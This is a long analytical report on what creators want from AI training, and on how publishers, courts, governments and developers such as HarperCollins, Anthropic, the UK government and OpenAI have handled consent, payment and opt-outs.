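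HarperCollins does not seem to have published how many authors accepted, and press accounts differ on how authors felt about the offer. The Bookseller's *HarperCollins and AI* called the mood "pretty positive", but Robert Gottlieb, chairman of the literary agency Trident Media Group, told Publishers Weekly that most of his authors were uneasy. Responses on social media were mostly hostile. Daniel Kibblesmith, who had received the offer for a picture book, posted it with the comment "Abominable", and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying "I'd probably do it for a billion dollars." But social media is a poor guide to how many authors signed, because those who took the $2,500 had no reason to announce it and may have feared readers' reactions.

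Some authors had reasons to refuse that had little to do with opposing AI training. Gottlieb's authors did not know who the buyer was. Gottlieb doubted that a three-year limit meant much, since a developer can't untrain a model when the licence ends. He also thought a better business model for authors might emerge later. The Association of American Literary Agents reminded its members that an early royalty rate for e-books had quickly become the industry standard, so an author who accepted half in 2024 might be helping to set that share for everyone. An author with these worries could refuse the first offer and accept a later one.

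An acceptance rate would therefore measure willingness to sell to this buyer at this price. It would cover only the authors HarperCollins approached, mostly writers of older non-fiction. It would still be better evidence about consent than the Unsplash study or the Anthropic settlement, because authors had to give up either money or control over their books.

### The Anthropic settlement

*Bartz v. Anthropic* concerned books that Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. The settlement covers 482,460 works, and the court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Rightsholders, who included publishers as well as authors, had four options.

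| What the rightsholder did | Payment | Right to sue over the past copying |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed | A share of about $3,000 a work | Given up |
| Did nothing | None, unless another rightsholder in the same work claimed | Given up |
| Objected but stayed in | A share if they or another rightsholder claimed | Given up once the court approved |
| Opted out | None | Kept |

Rightsholders claimed 440,490 works, or 91.3% of those in the settlement, according to the Authors Guild's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). The usual claim rate in a class action is around 10%. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works. It gives this as 0.03% of the works, but 1,802 is 0.37% of the 482,460 total. Nobody claimed the remaining 40,000 or so works (about 8%) or opted them out.

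Many of the claims came shortly before the deadline. When the authors' lawyers asked for final approval on 19 March 2026, rightsholders had claimed 264,809 works, or 55%. By the 30 March deadline, they had claimed about 176,000 more. The Authors Guild had been urging writers to file, and some publishers may have submitted long lists of titles near the end. Someone who saw only the 19 March figure might have thought that the owners of nearly half the books did not care about the money.

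### Why a claim was not consent

Filing a claim in the settlement did not give Anthropic permission to train on anything. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) explains that rightsholders gave up only their claims over how Anthropic had acquired and copied the listed works up to 25 August 2025. They can still sue over anything it does later or anything its models produce. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín counted this narrow release in the settlement's favour. A court had rejected the Google Books settlement in 2011 partly because it would also have released future claims.

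The settlement money compensated rightsholders for piracy. An earlier judge in the case, William Alsup, had already ruled that training on books was fair use, which left only the claims over the pirated libraries to settle. Anthropic must now destroy the pirated files, unless it has a legal duty to preserve them, and it has told the court that neither library was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. A novelist who would never license a book for training could therefore take the money without contradiction. Refusing it made sense only for someone who planned to sue, because rightsholders who did nothing gave up the same legal claims as those who took the money, and might not be paid.

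The 91.3% figure also can't show what proportion of authors wanted the money, because one rightsholder's claim counted for the whole work and the Authors Guild does not say how many claims came from authors and how many from publishers. An author who filed nothing still gets a share if the publisher claimed. A large publisher could claim thousands of the 440,490 works without any of their authors taking part, and it had good reason to, since publisher and author each get half by default for books other than educational works.

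Authors will get less per book from the Bartz v. Anthropic settlement than HarperCollins offered for a licence. The court awarded the lawyers about $101.6 million of the $187.5 million they requested, which leaves roughly $3,130 a work before interest, or about $1,560 for an author who splits it equally with a publisher. According to the settlement site in November, the first payments, about 70% of each award, should go out in the week of 23 November 2026.

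### Those who objected or opted out

The Authors Guild counts 54 objections and comments on the settlement, from class members and others. The judge overruled every objection. Some authors objected to who would be paid, because eligible books were missing from the list of works. She answered that they keep all their legal claims over those books. Others objected to the amount, saying $1.5 billion was too little when the law allows up to $150,000 a work. She replied that a trial might have left authors with nothing, and that about $3,000 a work is four times the $750 minimum, which is also the most common award in copyright cases.

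Opting out did not stop Anthropic from training on a book, though it looks more like a refusal. Unfamiliarity with the settlement explains little of the low number of opt-outs, since notices reached rightsholders for 99.5% of the works. Rightsholders who opted out gave up a fairly certain payment for the chance of a larger one. If a lawsuit would win either $150,000 or nothing, a 2% chance of winning is worth about as much as a payment of $3,130, before legal costs. If the court would award only the $750 minimum, even a certain win would leave the rightsholder worse off.

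By July 2026, writers who had opted out had filed at least three lawsuits. *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), from Writer Beware, a blog that warns writers about scams, estimates that the lawsuits cover about a third of the people who opted out.

Six authors, including the journalist John Carreyrou, sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. They want to keep control of their case and are seeking up to $150,000 per work from each company. They say that class settlements let such companies dispose of valuable claims "at bargain-basement rates". The court has since separated most of the other companies from the case.

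Daniel Benjamin Gilbert is suing Anthropic and wants to keep his publisher, Wiley, from sharing the proceeds. His contract says that if Wiley does not pursue an infringement after he asks it to, he may sue at his own expense and keep everything he wins. Gilbert says Wiley missed his 30-day deadline to reply and later told him it had filed a claim under the settlement. That claim had no effect because Gilbert had opted out, and one rightsholder's opt-out removes the work for all of them.

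In the largest suit, *Shakespeare v. Anthropic*, 100 authors, estates and publishers are each demanding a separate jury trial. Some of them missed the opt-out deadline and are asking the court to let them leave the settlement late. They want damages up to the legal maximum, an order barring Anthropic from infringing their copyrights in future, and an order requiring it to destroy its infringing copies. The two orders they seek are the closest thing to a refusal of AI use in the settlement's aftermath, though an order against infringement would not prevent training that a court considers fair use.

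Some authors may also have opted out more because of advertising than conviction. ClaimsHero, an Arizona law firm, recruited authors with the prospect of much larger payouts than the settlement's. It got into trouble with the court for not making clear that signing up authorised it to opt them out. It later told authors that more than 1,000 authors and publishers had signed up to "potentially pursue their case", but Writer Beware knew of only one lawsuit that the firm had helped to arrange.

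### Choices and survey answers

In the survey of British novelists, 93% said they would probably or definitely opt out of AI training, yet rightsholders opted only 0.37% of works out of the Anthropic settlement. The two choices had different consequences. Novelists would have lost nothing by opting out under the British government's proposed rule. Opting out of the settlement meant giving up a payment and probably hiring a lawyer, and it left Anthropic as free to train as before. Most of the novelists could have answered the survey sincerely and still have claimed a settlement payment.

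The claim rate fits better with the ALCS survey, in which far more writers wanted a share of money already secured than would support a training licence. The settlement also offered money that someone else had already won, so a high claim rate was likely even among writers who would refuse a licence.

HarperCollins's offer was closer to the licence in the Authors Guild's 2023 survey, which 38% of writers said they would accept and 29% were unsure about. Under an opt-in, not signing has the same effect as refusing, so acceptance would have been 38% if none of the undecided writers had signed and 67% if the $2,500 had persuaded them all. HarperCollins could narrow that range by publishing how many authors it approached and how many signed.

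## What have governments assumed creators want?

In December 2024, the UK government proposed letting AI developers train on any work they had lawful access to unless the rightsholder objected. Ministers thought this would give creators control over their work, but only about 3% of respondents to the public consultation chose the plan.

### The British plan

The consultation ran until 25 February 2025 and had three aims. Rightsholders should control the use of their work and be able to charge for it. Developers should have easy, lawful access to large amounts of online material, and everyone should be able to find out more about what developers had used. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) lists the four options:

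- Option 0 would leave the law alone.
- Option 1 would strengthen copyright so that developers needed a licence in all cases.
- Option 2 would create a broad exception for data mining, with no opt-out.
- Option 3, which the government preferred, would create an exception with an opt-out and add rules on transparency.

On paper, British creators already had more control than option 3 would have given them. A developer who copied the lighthouse drawing in Britain generally needed permission, even if the illustrator had never mentioned AI. Under option 3, the developer could have copied it unless the illustrator objected. In exchange, the government offered clearer rules on what counts as a valid objection and more information about what developers had used. A right to forbid copying is of little use to an illustrator who can't find out that it happened, so a weaker right that was easier to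 use could have been an improvement, provided that creators were able to object and developers took notice.

### What respondents chose

The UK government published two sets of results. In December 2025 it counted only the answers people gave through its online form. In its March 2026 report, it added the preferences it could identify in emails.

| Option | Online answers (10,112 responses) | Online and emailed answers (11,520 responses) |
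|---|---|---|
| 1. Licensing in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| 0. No change | 7% | 10% |
| 3. Exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| 2. Broad exception | 0.5% | Fewest of the four |

Another 1.5% of the online respondents did not choose an option.

Options 0 and 1 have much the same copyright rule, under which developers generally need permission. Together they drew 95% of the online answers and 91% of all answers. Many supporters of option 1 were satisfied with existing copyright law and wanted help enforcing it, above all through transparency rules.

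The emails seem to have split differently from the online answers, where option 1 was more than 12 times as popular as option 0. If the percentages cover every response in each group, about 430 emails supported option 1 and about 440 supported option 0, although rounding could shift either number by about 100. The demand that developers ask permission is therefore much clearer than the demand for stronger copyright.

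More than 3,000 responses followed templates that interested organisations or individuals had written and circulated. If 3,000 of these came through the online form and all chose option 1, the worst case for licensing, removing them would reduce support from 88% (about 8,899 of 10,112 online answers) to 83% (5,899 of 7,112). The government also says the templates made up just under a third of responses, which could mean as many as 3,800. Removing that many would still leave support at 81%.

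Copied letters therefore don't explain the result, but excluding them doesn't make the remaining respondents representative. Those respondents still chose to take part, and some may have written in their own words because of what the National Law Review describes as a "well-coordinated campaign" by high-profile rightsholders. The sample still leaves out illustrators who never heard of the consultation. Excluding the letters may even make it less representative, since people who send a template can sincerely agree with it. The respondents also included record labels, publishers and technology companies, so 83% is not an estimate of what creators think.

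The answers also don't show what creators would accept from a developer, because both those who would refuse every offer and those who hoped to sell had reason to choose option 1. But the government needed to know whether creators would regard an opt-out as control, and on that point the answers agree with the Cambridge survey on the novel, in which 86% preferred an opt-in with payment.

### Too few objections or too many

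Creators opposed the plan partly on principle. UK Music, which represents the British music industry, told the government that "consent must be obtained, never assumed". Others thought an opt-out could not work in practice, even if they accepted it in principle. The Creators' Rights Alliance, an umbrella body for creators' organisations, called it "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for those with many works. According to one template letter, small creators were the least likely to reserve their rights and the most exposed to competition from AI.

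Much of the difficulty is that an objection can apply to a location, such as a website, or to a work itself. The usual tool, a file called robots.txt, lists the parts of a website that crawlers should avoid, so it does not cover copies on other people's sites. Rightsholders therefore wanted objections to apply to every copy of a work. Developers wanted signals that their crawlers could read when collecting material. OpenAI feared that later objections would create "a cycle of verification, removal, and retraining".

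People who create a work together may disagree about its use in training. If a song's lyricist objects and its composer does not, the developer may not know whether it can use the song. The government had not settled that question, or whether a collecting society could object for all its members.

Several large developers opposed the plan for the opposite reason. They thought objecting could be made easy, and so many rightsholders would then object that the exception would be of little use. They preferred option 2, which Anthropic said would provide legal certainty. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, said other options would favour the "tech giants" over startups. Google supported a modified version of option 3 and pointed to robots.txt as an existing means of control.

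The government described two possible outcomes in its report and could not say which was more likely. If many rightsholders objected, developers would need licences for most valuable material, much as they already did. If few objected, the result would resemble option 2. Both could happen, for different rightsholders, because a large publisher can reserve its rights in thousands of books with one policy, while illustrators would each have to learn about the rule and act on it.

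The second outcome would also make creators look more willing than they are. Suppose 1,000 illustrators have work online and 600 want to keep it out of training. If a quarter of the 600 manage to object properly, developers leave out 150 portfolios and use 850, including 450 whose owners wanted them kept out. A minister who counted objections would conclude that 85% of illustrators are content, when the true figure is 40%.

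In the Anthropic settlement, some rightsholders did nothing, even though they could have claimed payment and nearly all of them had received notices. Illustrators are not paid for opting out of AI training and probably receive no notice that they can, so inaction would probably be much more common among them.

Some opponents also argued that the plan was unlawful. International treaties allow copyright exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with a work's normal exploitation or unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. The British Copyright Council said that options 2 and 3 failed every part of this test. The argument is strongest for works that developers already pay to use, because free training would replace a sale, and weaker for old holiday photographs that nobody would license. Szpunar's provisional view of the similar EU exception conflicts with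 the Council's argument.

### Why the government chose nothing

On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", as Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026) reports. Opposition from creators had made option 3 hard to defend, and developers' doubts had weakened the economic case for it. The government also admitted it had little evidence of how copyright affects AI development in Britain or how much investment a change would bring.

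The government did not adopt option 1, despite its popularity. British law already required licences for most commercial training in the country, but large developers told the government that they train their main models elsewhere, usually in the United States. To cover those models, Parliament would have to apply British copyright rules to foreign models when companies offer them to British users, as some rightsholders asked. The government feared that developers would then withdraw their models, delay them or remove features, which would harm the many British businesses that build on them. It also rejected option 2 for the time being, because it considered that option the greatest threat to licensing income.

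Britain ended up with option 0, at least for now. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), a law firm's note on the report, confirms that copying protected works in the UK for commercial AI training still requires a licence. Most respondents wanted that rule, but few got the enforcement measures they also wanted.

The government is still considering a narrower exception for purposes such as scientific research or online safety. Under it, a laboratory could search journal articles for possible medicines, but a company could not train a music generator that competes with musicians. This exception rests on a different assumption, that creators mind competition and other people's profits more than machine analysis. The surveys and interviews give this some support. The most common answer among artists in Lovato and colleagues' study was that they needed no payment as long as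 for-profit companies did not profit, and many of the writers Gero and colleagues interviewed were more relaxed about non-profit developers. Some broadcasters and content distributors also told the government that they could accept flexibility for AI that performs a task without generating new content.

A model's purpose can change after training. For example, a university might train a model for research and later sell it to a company. RELX, which publishes academic journals, asked for guidance saying that anyone who commercialises a model trained under the existing non-commercial exception must first license the works used to train it. Without such a rule, a developer could train a model under the exception and profit from it later. Even with the rule, creators who object to AI as such, or who want to decide which research to support, would have no say over the use of their work in non-commercial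 training.

### The EU's opt-out

The EU adopted its exception with an opt-out in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released, so its lawmakers could not have known how creators would feel about chatbots and image generators. The rule assumes that rightsholders who object to automated analysis will say so and that the rest don't mind.

In *The Battle for Data*, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as a compromise because developers do not have to negotiate over every item and rightsholders can still refuse. Meta funded the research, which Biga carried out for the Lisbon Council, a think tank. Biga nonetheless writes that no rule can give both sides the most they could get, because easier access for developers means smaller direct benefits for rightsholders. He also accepts that an opt-out works only with standard, machine-readable objections and clear rules on which ones are valid.

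The EU does not yet have such a standard. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission from the organisation behind widely used free licences, says there is no agreed way to object and developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It proposes a common standard and an EU register of objections. A register could help the illustrator whose drawing appears on other people's websites, provided developers could recognise the copies. Wham's *Copyright & AI* (2026), published on a technology industry site, warns the European Commission against requiring opt-out methods that do not work and would make AI development more expensive. Wham would leave the matter to international standards. Both consider the present tools inadequate, but they disagree about how much the EU should impose.

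Even a perfect opt-out would not guarantee payment. The hope is that rightsholders who can refuse permission can then charge for it, but that requires bargaining power. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) doubts that news publishers have it. He counts 34 assumptions about the market in Szpunar's opinion in the Google case, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain, and Schrepel says no competition authority has found that they can. If a publisher with lawyers and a large archive struggles to get Google to pay, a freelance illustrator will hardly do better.

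The rule is in force, but the courts have not settled its scope. Courts in Hamburg have held that it covers copying to assemble a training dataset. Szpunar thinks it generally covers training too, but he advised the Court of Justice not to answer the question in this case because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. His opinion does not bind the judges (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). Two more cases on generative AI have reached the court from Hungary (Kluwer Copyright Blog, *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*, 2026).

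Szpunar would give news publishers more protection against chatbots that retrieve their articles. A chatbot could infringe a publisher's rights if it bypassed a paywall, or if its answer reused an article's wording so recognisably that readers no longer needed the original. The chatbot could still report the facts. This protection would help publishers whose articles a chatbot closely paraphrases, but it would not address the use of their archives for training.

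European politicians may change the rule before the judges have finished interpreting it. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to urge new rules protecting creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). The Commission has started gathering views on possible measures. Its latest consultation, announced in *La Commission sollicite un retour d’information sur les défis*, ran from 29 September to 3 November, the day Szpunar delivered his opinion. The consultation also covered piracy of live events, payments to music performers and producers, and scientific research, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

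### India's mandatory licence

The Indian proposal assumes that creators want payment and don't need the right to refuse. The ALCS survey gives this some support, because far more British writers would join a scheme that had already secured payment than would support a licence for training.

However, creators who want a share of the money may still object to losing the choice. A mandatory licence would pay even the writers who told ALCS they would not take money for something they considered wrong. It would also override the choices of writers who would sell an old book but hold back a new one. All of this evidence comes from outside India, so it is a weak guide to what Indian creators want.

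The licence would also prevent rightsholders from selling exclusive access to their work. The UK government notes that many rightsholders and developers prefer exclusive deals. Suppose a developer would pay £10 million to be the only company training on a newspaper's archive, because this would give its chatbot an advantage over rivals. If the law gives every developer access to the archive at a set rate, the newspaper can no longer charge extra for exclusivity. An illustrator whom no developer would have approached loses no such premium and may earn a little from the licence. A mandatory licence is therefore likely to appeal more to creators with no prospect of a private deal than to large rightsholders.

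Under the proposal, developers would pay when they commercialise their AI systems. Researchers who never sell anything would not pay, which many writers would probably accept. But a company could release a model for free and let other businesses earn money from it, so the definition of commercialisation would matter a great deal to creators. The rate would too, and the UK government expects it to be hard to find one that all sides consider fair.

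The Indian department consulted on its plan until 6 February 2026. When the UK government described the proposal in March, India had not announced how it would proceed.

### Levies

A levy also replaces permission with money, but creators may have no individual claim to that money. Creative Commons supports a levy that would pay into a general fund for the "open information ecosystem" and rejects a right to remuneration. This makes sense for people who publish freely and want others to keep doing so, but it would disappoint a composer who wants to be paid for the use of particular tracks.

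Open Future, which campaigns for open digital resources, proposes a collective payment system for creators in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026). The proposal starts from the European Commission's aims of helping creators earn more and giving developers easier access to copyrighted works. Stricter opt-outs would make access harder, and broader exceptions would leave rightsholders unpaid. Open Future argues that individual licences can't resolve this conflict, because deals happen between the largest developers and the largest rightsholders, and no licensing market could cover most of the material that developers use.

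Not all developers oppose a levy. Mistral, a French AI company, called for a European content levy earlier in 2026. Researchers at Bournemouth University's Centre for Intellectual Property Policy and Management told the UK government that combining a copyright exception with a levy would spare developers upfront licensing costs. Developers may prefer a predictable charge to lawsuits over individual books, so their support for a levy is not evidence that creators would accept one.

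There is little evidence from creators themselves about levies. Hardly any of the artists surveyed by Lovato and colleagues chose a tax, though they were not promised the proceeds, and respondents to the New Zealand survey were asked about levies and training licences together. Much larger shares of writers have supported collective licensing, which, unlike most levies, lets people opt out.

One advantage of levies over national copyright rules is that they can cover models trained abroad. Open Future would base its levy system partly on the EU's rules about who may sell products there, which can apply to a company that trained its model in California and sells access in Paris. A levy only on copying within the EU would miss that company and might encourage others to train abroad.

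As of November 2026, the levy was still a proposal in Europe. The UK government listed payment by levy or statutory licence as an alternative to its four options, but noted that this had drawn less support than a narrow exception.

### Australia's refusal of an exception

Australia announced in October 2025 that it would not introduce a text and data mining exception. In doing so, it assumed that creators want developers to ask before using their work, and that requiring permission gives creators enough power to negotiate the other terms.

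The first part of this has better support than any other government's assumption. Nine in ten ALCS members wanted developers to ask permission, and nine in ten respondents to the British consultation chose an option that kept the need for it. In the region, 93% of the APRA AMCOS members who replied to Goldmedia's survey wanted copyright holders to be involved commercially. That result fits the Australian decision, but the question was about sharing in the business of AI, so it does not show that musicians would prefer no exception to, for example, one with generous payments.

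The second part is doubtful, because copyright applies country by country. A developer who copies an Australian painter's work in the United States will rely on American law, whatever the Australian government decides. The Startup Coalition made the same point about Britain, saying models "will still be trained on UK data" even if rightsholders opted out. Refusing an exception protects creators mainly from developers who work locally. These are often small companies adapting existing models to specialised uses, while the largest developers can train elsewhere.

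Refusing an exception may still be worthwhile because it preserves the rights creators would need if courts or lawmakers later restricted training abroad. A government would also find it hard to repeal an exception once an industry depended on it. The UK government's March report describes Australia as still working with its creative and AI industries on matters of common interest.

### Disclosure laws

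Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that creators could enforce their rights if they knew what developers had used. Creators want this information. Four in five of the US artists surveyed by Lovato and colleagues thought developers should have to disclose their training images in detail, and the British creative industries told the government that transparency was the key to enforcement. Technology companies also said they supported transparency, but they wanted general commitments led by the industry.

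If a law lets a developer say only that it used "publicly available images from the web", an illustrator can't tell whether the lighthouse drawing was among them. Phelan, in *Protect creators' rights*, a British petition with more than 10,000 signatures, asked for enough detail for creators to identify their works, negotiate licences and enforce their rights. Because a dataset can contain billions of images, often without names or titles, a developer would probably have to provide a searchable list of web addresses or a tool that compares pictures.

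Disclosure is also unlikely to lead to payment unless creators have a right they can use. Suppose the illustrator finds the lighthouse in the records of three developers. One copied it in Britain without a licence, so the illustrator may have a claim for damages. Another copied it in the EU before the illustrator had objected, which was probably lawful. The third copied it in Singapore, where the exception gives creators no way to object. Only the British copy is likely to lead to payment. The illustrator could still object to future use in the EU, and many creators may value the knowledge for its own sake.

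In the EU, the AI Act requires developers to publish information about their training data using an official template, and Creative Commons wants the Commission to develop better ways to implement this. The rules were under review in March 2026, when the UK government reported that parts of the United States had also introduced transparency rules. Britain has not decided on its own rules. On 27 August, the government replied to Phelan's petition, saying it was examining what information creators would find useful and what developers could reasonably provide. This is part of a wider review of how creators can control their work online, and in October the House of Commons committee chair asked when the government would publish it.

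### Private licensing

Governments that leave payment to the market assume that creators can get acceptable deals from developers, or that whoever owns the copyright will get one for them. Many British rightsholders asked their government to stay out of the licensing market and concentrate on transparency, which they expected to lead developers to negotiate. The government agreed in March not to intervene for now.

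Some of the evidence on licensing is encouraging. The Independent Publishers' Guild, whose members are mostly small companies, said that 39% of them had already licensed content to AI companies or were in active talks. Getty Images said it pays out a share of the fees for all the content it licenses. Licences can also contain promises from the developer that no copyright exception includes, such as to credit its sources, restrict what it does with the model or submit to an audit. HarperCollins's deal, for example, limited word-for-word reproduction.

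But these are mostly deals with companies that own or manage many works. The Creators' Rights Alliance said few deals had benefited individual creators and that any payments would be very small. The Association of Independent Music said only "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent record labels. The Publishers Association cited an estimate that developers spend 0.1% of their budgets on licensing. Publishers have an interest in making that share look low, but even if it were ten times higher, it would be 1%.

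A private deal can also happen without the creator noticing. Reddit has agreements that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts, which the users licensed to Reddit when they accepted its terms of service. An illustrator who posted the lighthouse there for comments in 2019 may therefore have licensed it to two AI developers without being paid or making a real decision. Copyright law counts this as permission, but few of the creators who told ALCS that developers should ask would say this is what they meant.

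Developers need licences less in the United States than in Britain, because they can plead fair use if they cannot agree on a price. That weakens creators' position in negotiations while the defence might succeed. By March 2026 rightsholders and creators had reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases involving AI in the United States. If the courts narrow fair use, licences will become more valuable without any new law, which would also benefit British creators whose work developers copy in America. If the courts widen it, developers will have little reason to pay for anything they can find on the open web.

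### Demands and remedies compared

None of these remedies for training restricts imitation of a creator's style, and laws on digital replicas cover only voices and likenesses. The remedies also do little to ensure that creators are credited. The table compares what each remedy would give creators if it worked as intended.

| Remedy | Consent | Payment | Credit | Protection against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
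| Licensing in all cases, or no exception (UK option 1, Australia) | Yes, from the rightsholder, for copying in that country | If the rightsholder agrees a deal | If the licence requires it | If the licence limits outputs |
| Exception with opt-out (EU, UK option 3) | Only a chance to object | If an objection leads to a deal | No | No |
| Broad exception (Singapore, UK option 2) | No | No | No | No |
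| Mandatory licence (India's proposal) | No | Yes, through collecting societies | No | No |
| Levy | No | Yes, but possibly to culture in general | No | No |
| Disclosure law | No, but helps creators check that developers respected a refusal | No, but helps creators claim it | A record of use, without names on outputs | No |
| Private licensing | From the rightsholder, who may not be the creator | Yes, mainly to large rightsholders | If the contract requires it | If the contract limits outputs |

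## What rules have AI developers adopted?

AI developers can change how they collect data or what their models produce without a new law. A developer norm is a rule that a company applies to itself, whether or not the law requires it. The clearest norms restrict what models produce. When developers train models on creators' work, they more often give creators a way to object than ask permission first.

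### Ways to keep work out of training

Website owners usually refuse AI training by adding a line to their site's robots.txt file. Since August 2023, OpenAI has told them how to block GPTBot, the crawler that gathers its training data, and Google and Anthropic offer similar controls. An illustrator has to name each company's crawler and update the list as new ones appear. Blocking every crawler is quicker, but it also blocks search engines, so customers may no longer find the illustrator's website. Many developers can also ignore the file without breaking any law, and Creative Commons complains that they do.

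OpenAI has also offered a form for creators to ask it to exclude their work from future training. TechCrunch found that the process was cumbersome for images and did not cover video or audio, according to the business news site People Matters. If an illustrator had to submit 200 pictures one at a time, at five minutes each, it would take almost 17 hours.

On 7 May 2024 OpenAI announced a more ambitious tool, Media Manager. Goldman (2024) reported in *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* that creators would be able to claim their works and specify whether OpenAI could train on them. OpenAI said the tool would "identify copyrighted text, images, audio, and video" across multiple sources (quoted in *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool*, 2025). Unlike a line in robots.txt, an objection made through Media Manager could have covered the copy of the lighthouse drawing on a customer's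 website. But OpenAI would have needed a way to check that whoever claimed the drawing owned it.

OpenAI had promised to release Media Manager, its opt-out tool, by 2025. It missed that deadline and stopped mentioning the tool, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). The last update came the previous August, when a spokesperson said the tool was still in development. A former employee told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority."

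Some creators had disliked the plan from the start. One musician complained on the day of the announcement that it ignored the work OpenAI had already taken. Ed Newton-Rex, founder of Fairly Trained, a non-profit that certifies developers who get permission for their training data, objected that the plan put the burden on creators. "Most creators will never even hear about it, let alone use it," he told TechCrunch. He also expected companies to point to the tool when defending their use of everyone else's work.

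A developer that trains only on licensed work has less need for an opt-out. Adobe has marketed its image generator Firefly as trained this way since 2023. It said it had trained the first version on its own stock library, openly licensed pictures and works whose copyright had expired. Contributors to the stock library had granted Adobe broad rights when they uploaded their pictures, often before image generators existed, and some complained that they had never agreed to help build an image generator. A picture can therefore be licensed even if nobody asked the photographer about AI. HarperCollins, by contrast, did ask its authors about AI.

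### Sora 2's first week

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Is Going To Let Copyright Holders Opt Out of Sora 2* explains that the system would not generate recognisable public figures without their consent, and that people could control who made videos of them. But OpenAI assumed it had permission to use fictional characters unless the rightsholder objected.

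Users soon made videos of SpongeBob SquarePants, Pikachu and Mario, including one of SpongeBob as a dictator giving a speech. Talent agencies and studios warned clients to opt out, and lawyers predicted lawsuits, according to the animation news site Cartoon Brew.

In *Sora update #1*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised rightsholders control over their characters "similar to the opt-in model for likeness", including the power to forbid their use. Free Malaysia Today's *OpenAI to boost content owners’ control for Sora AI video app* (2025) dates the post to Friday 3 October, three days after the launch. Altman also said that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with rightsholders who allowed their characters to be used. He gave no percentage and said the company still had to find a way to make money from video.

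OpenAI's consent rule for depicting people in Sora also had a gap, because the dead cannot consent. Users made clips of Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television presenter Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. OpenAI acted only after an outcry from family estates and an actors' union, according to NPR's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026).

OpenAI could have predicted the reaction to its rule for characters. A year earlier, nine in ten ALCS members had said that developers should ask before training on their work, and rightsholders were unlikely to object less to finished videos of their characters. Altman defended the decision by saying that the company had discussed the question at length before the launch, and could "do more than just theorize" once people were using the product. He has a point, because a studio knows better what it wants to forbid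 after seeing videos such as one of SpongeBob as a dictator. But OpenAI could have learned much of this from a trial with rightsholders who had agreed to take part, instead of experimenting on those who had not.

This mistake was fairly easy to correct, because a company can start blocking a character in new videos at any time. A wrong default for training would be much harder to undo. Neither change Altman announced concerned the material OpenAI had used to train Sora.

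The new rule also gave control to rightsholders, so a studio could allow fan videos of a cartoon character without asking the animators who drew it or the actor who voices it.

Some rightsholders were willing to license their work to AI developers on their own terms. Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for AI video and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A studio can reject a default and still sell a licence, like the writers who would opt out first and negotiate afterwards. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) adds that the deal was in stock warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price), with no cash licensing fee. It is hard to see how an animator would have received a share of those warrants.

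The deal ended in March 2026, when OpenAI announced that it would discontinue Sora. A source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Downloads of the app had fallen 45% by January. Stricter rules may have made the app less attractive, but its novelty was probably wearing off too, so the fall does not measure how many downloads a developer loses by asking permission.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

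OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells them to "respect creators, their work, and their intellectual property rights" while trying to be helpful. OpenAI gives this rule its highest level of authority, so neither users nor businesses that build on the models can switch it off.

The document gives two examples. If a user asks for the lyrics of a song still in copyright, the model should refuse to give them in full and might offer to analyse the song's themes. If a user asks for a paywalled news article, the model should decline and ask what the user wants to know about the subject. Both examples are about access to existing works. The rule does not mention imitating a style, crediting the people whose work influenced an answer, or paying anyone. It governs only the model's answers, so it does not limit what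 OpenAI trains on.

A separate rule makes an exception for material that users supply. The model should translate, summarise or paraphrase such text even if it would normally refuse to produce the original, and should assume that the user has the right to provide it. Read literally, the rule lets someone paste in a song's lyrics and have them translated, even though the model would refuse a request for the lyrics themselves. OpenAI reasons that a person who already has the text can do little extra harm with a new version of it. That is convincing for a fan who wants to understand a French song, but less so for someone who pastes in a novel chapter by chapter and asks for a reworded copy to sell.

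OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including minimising harm and being honest. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them "philosophically and practically similar". He criticised one change that could matter to creators, which is that OpenAI's explanation of the purpose of its highest-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law. If those rules follow copyright law closely, creators can expect firm protection against copied lyrics but much less against copied styles.

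Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its model Claude, although it does not fully apply to some models built for specialised uses. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. A model trained to use judgement may be better at spotting a user who is having a whole novel reworded through a series of requests, because no single request looks unusual. But outsiders will find it harder to establish whether such a model has broken a rule.

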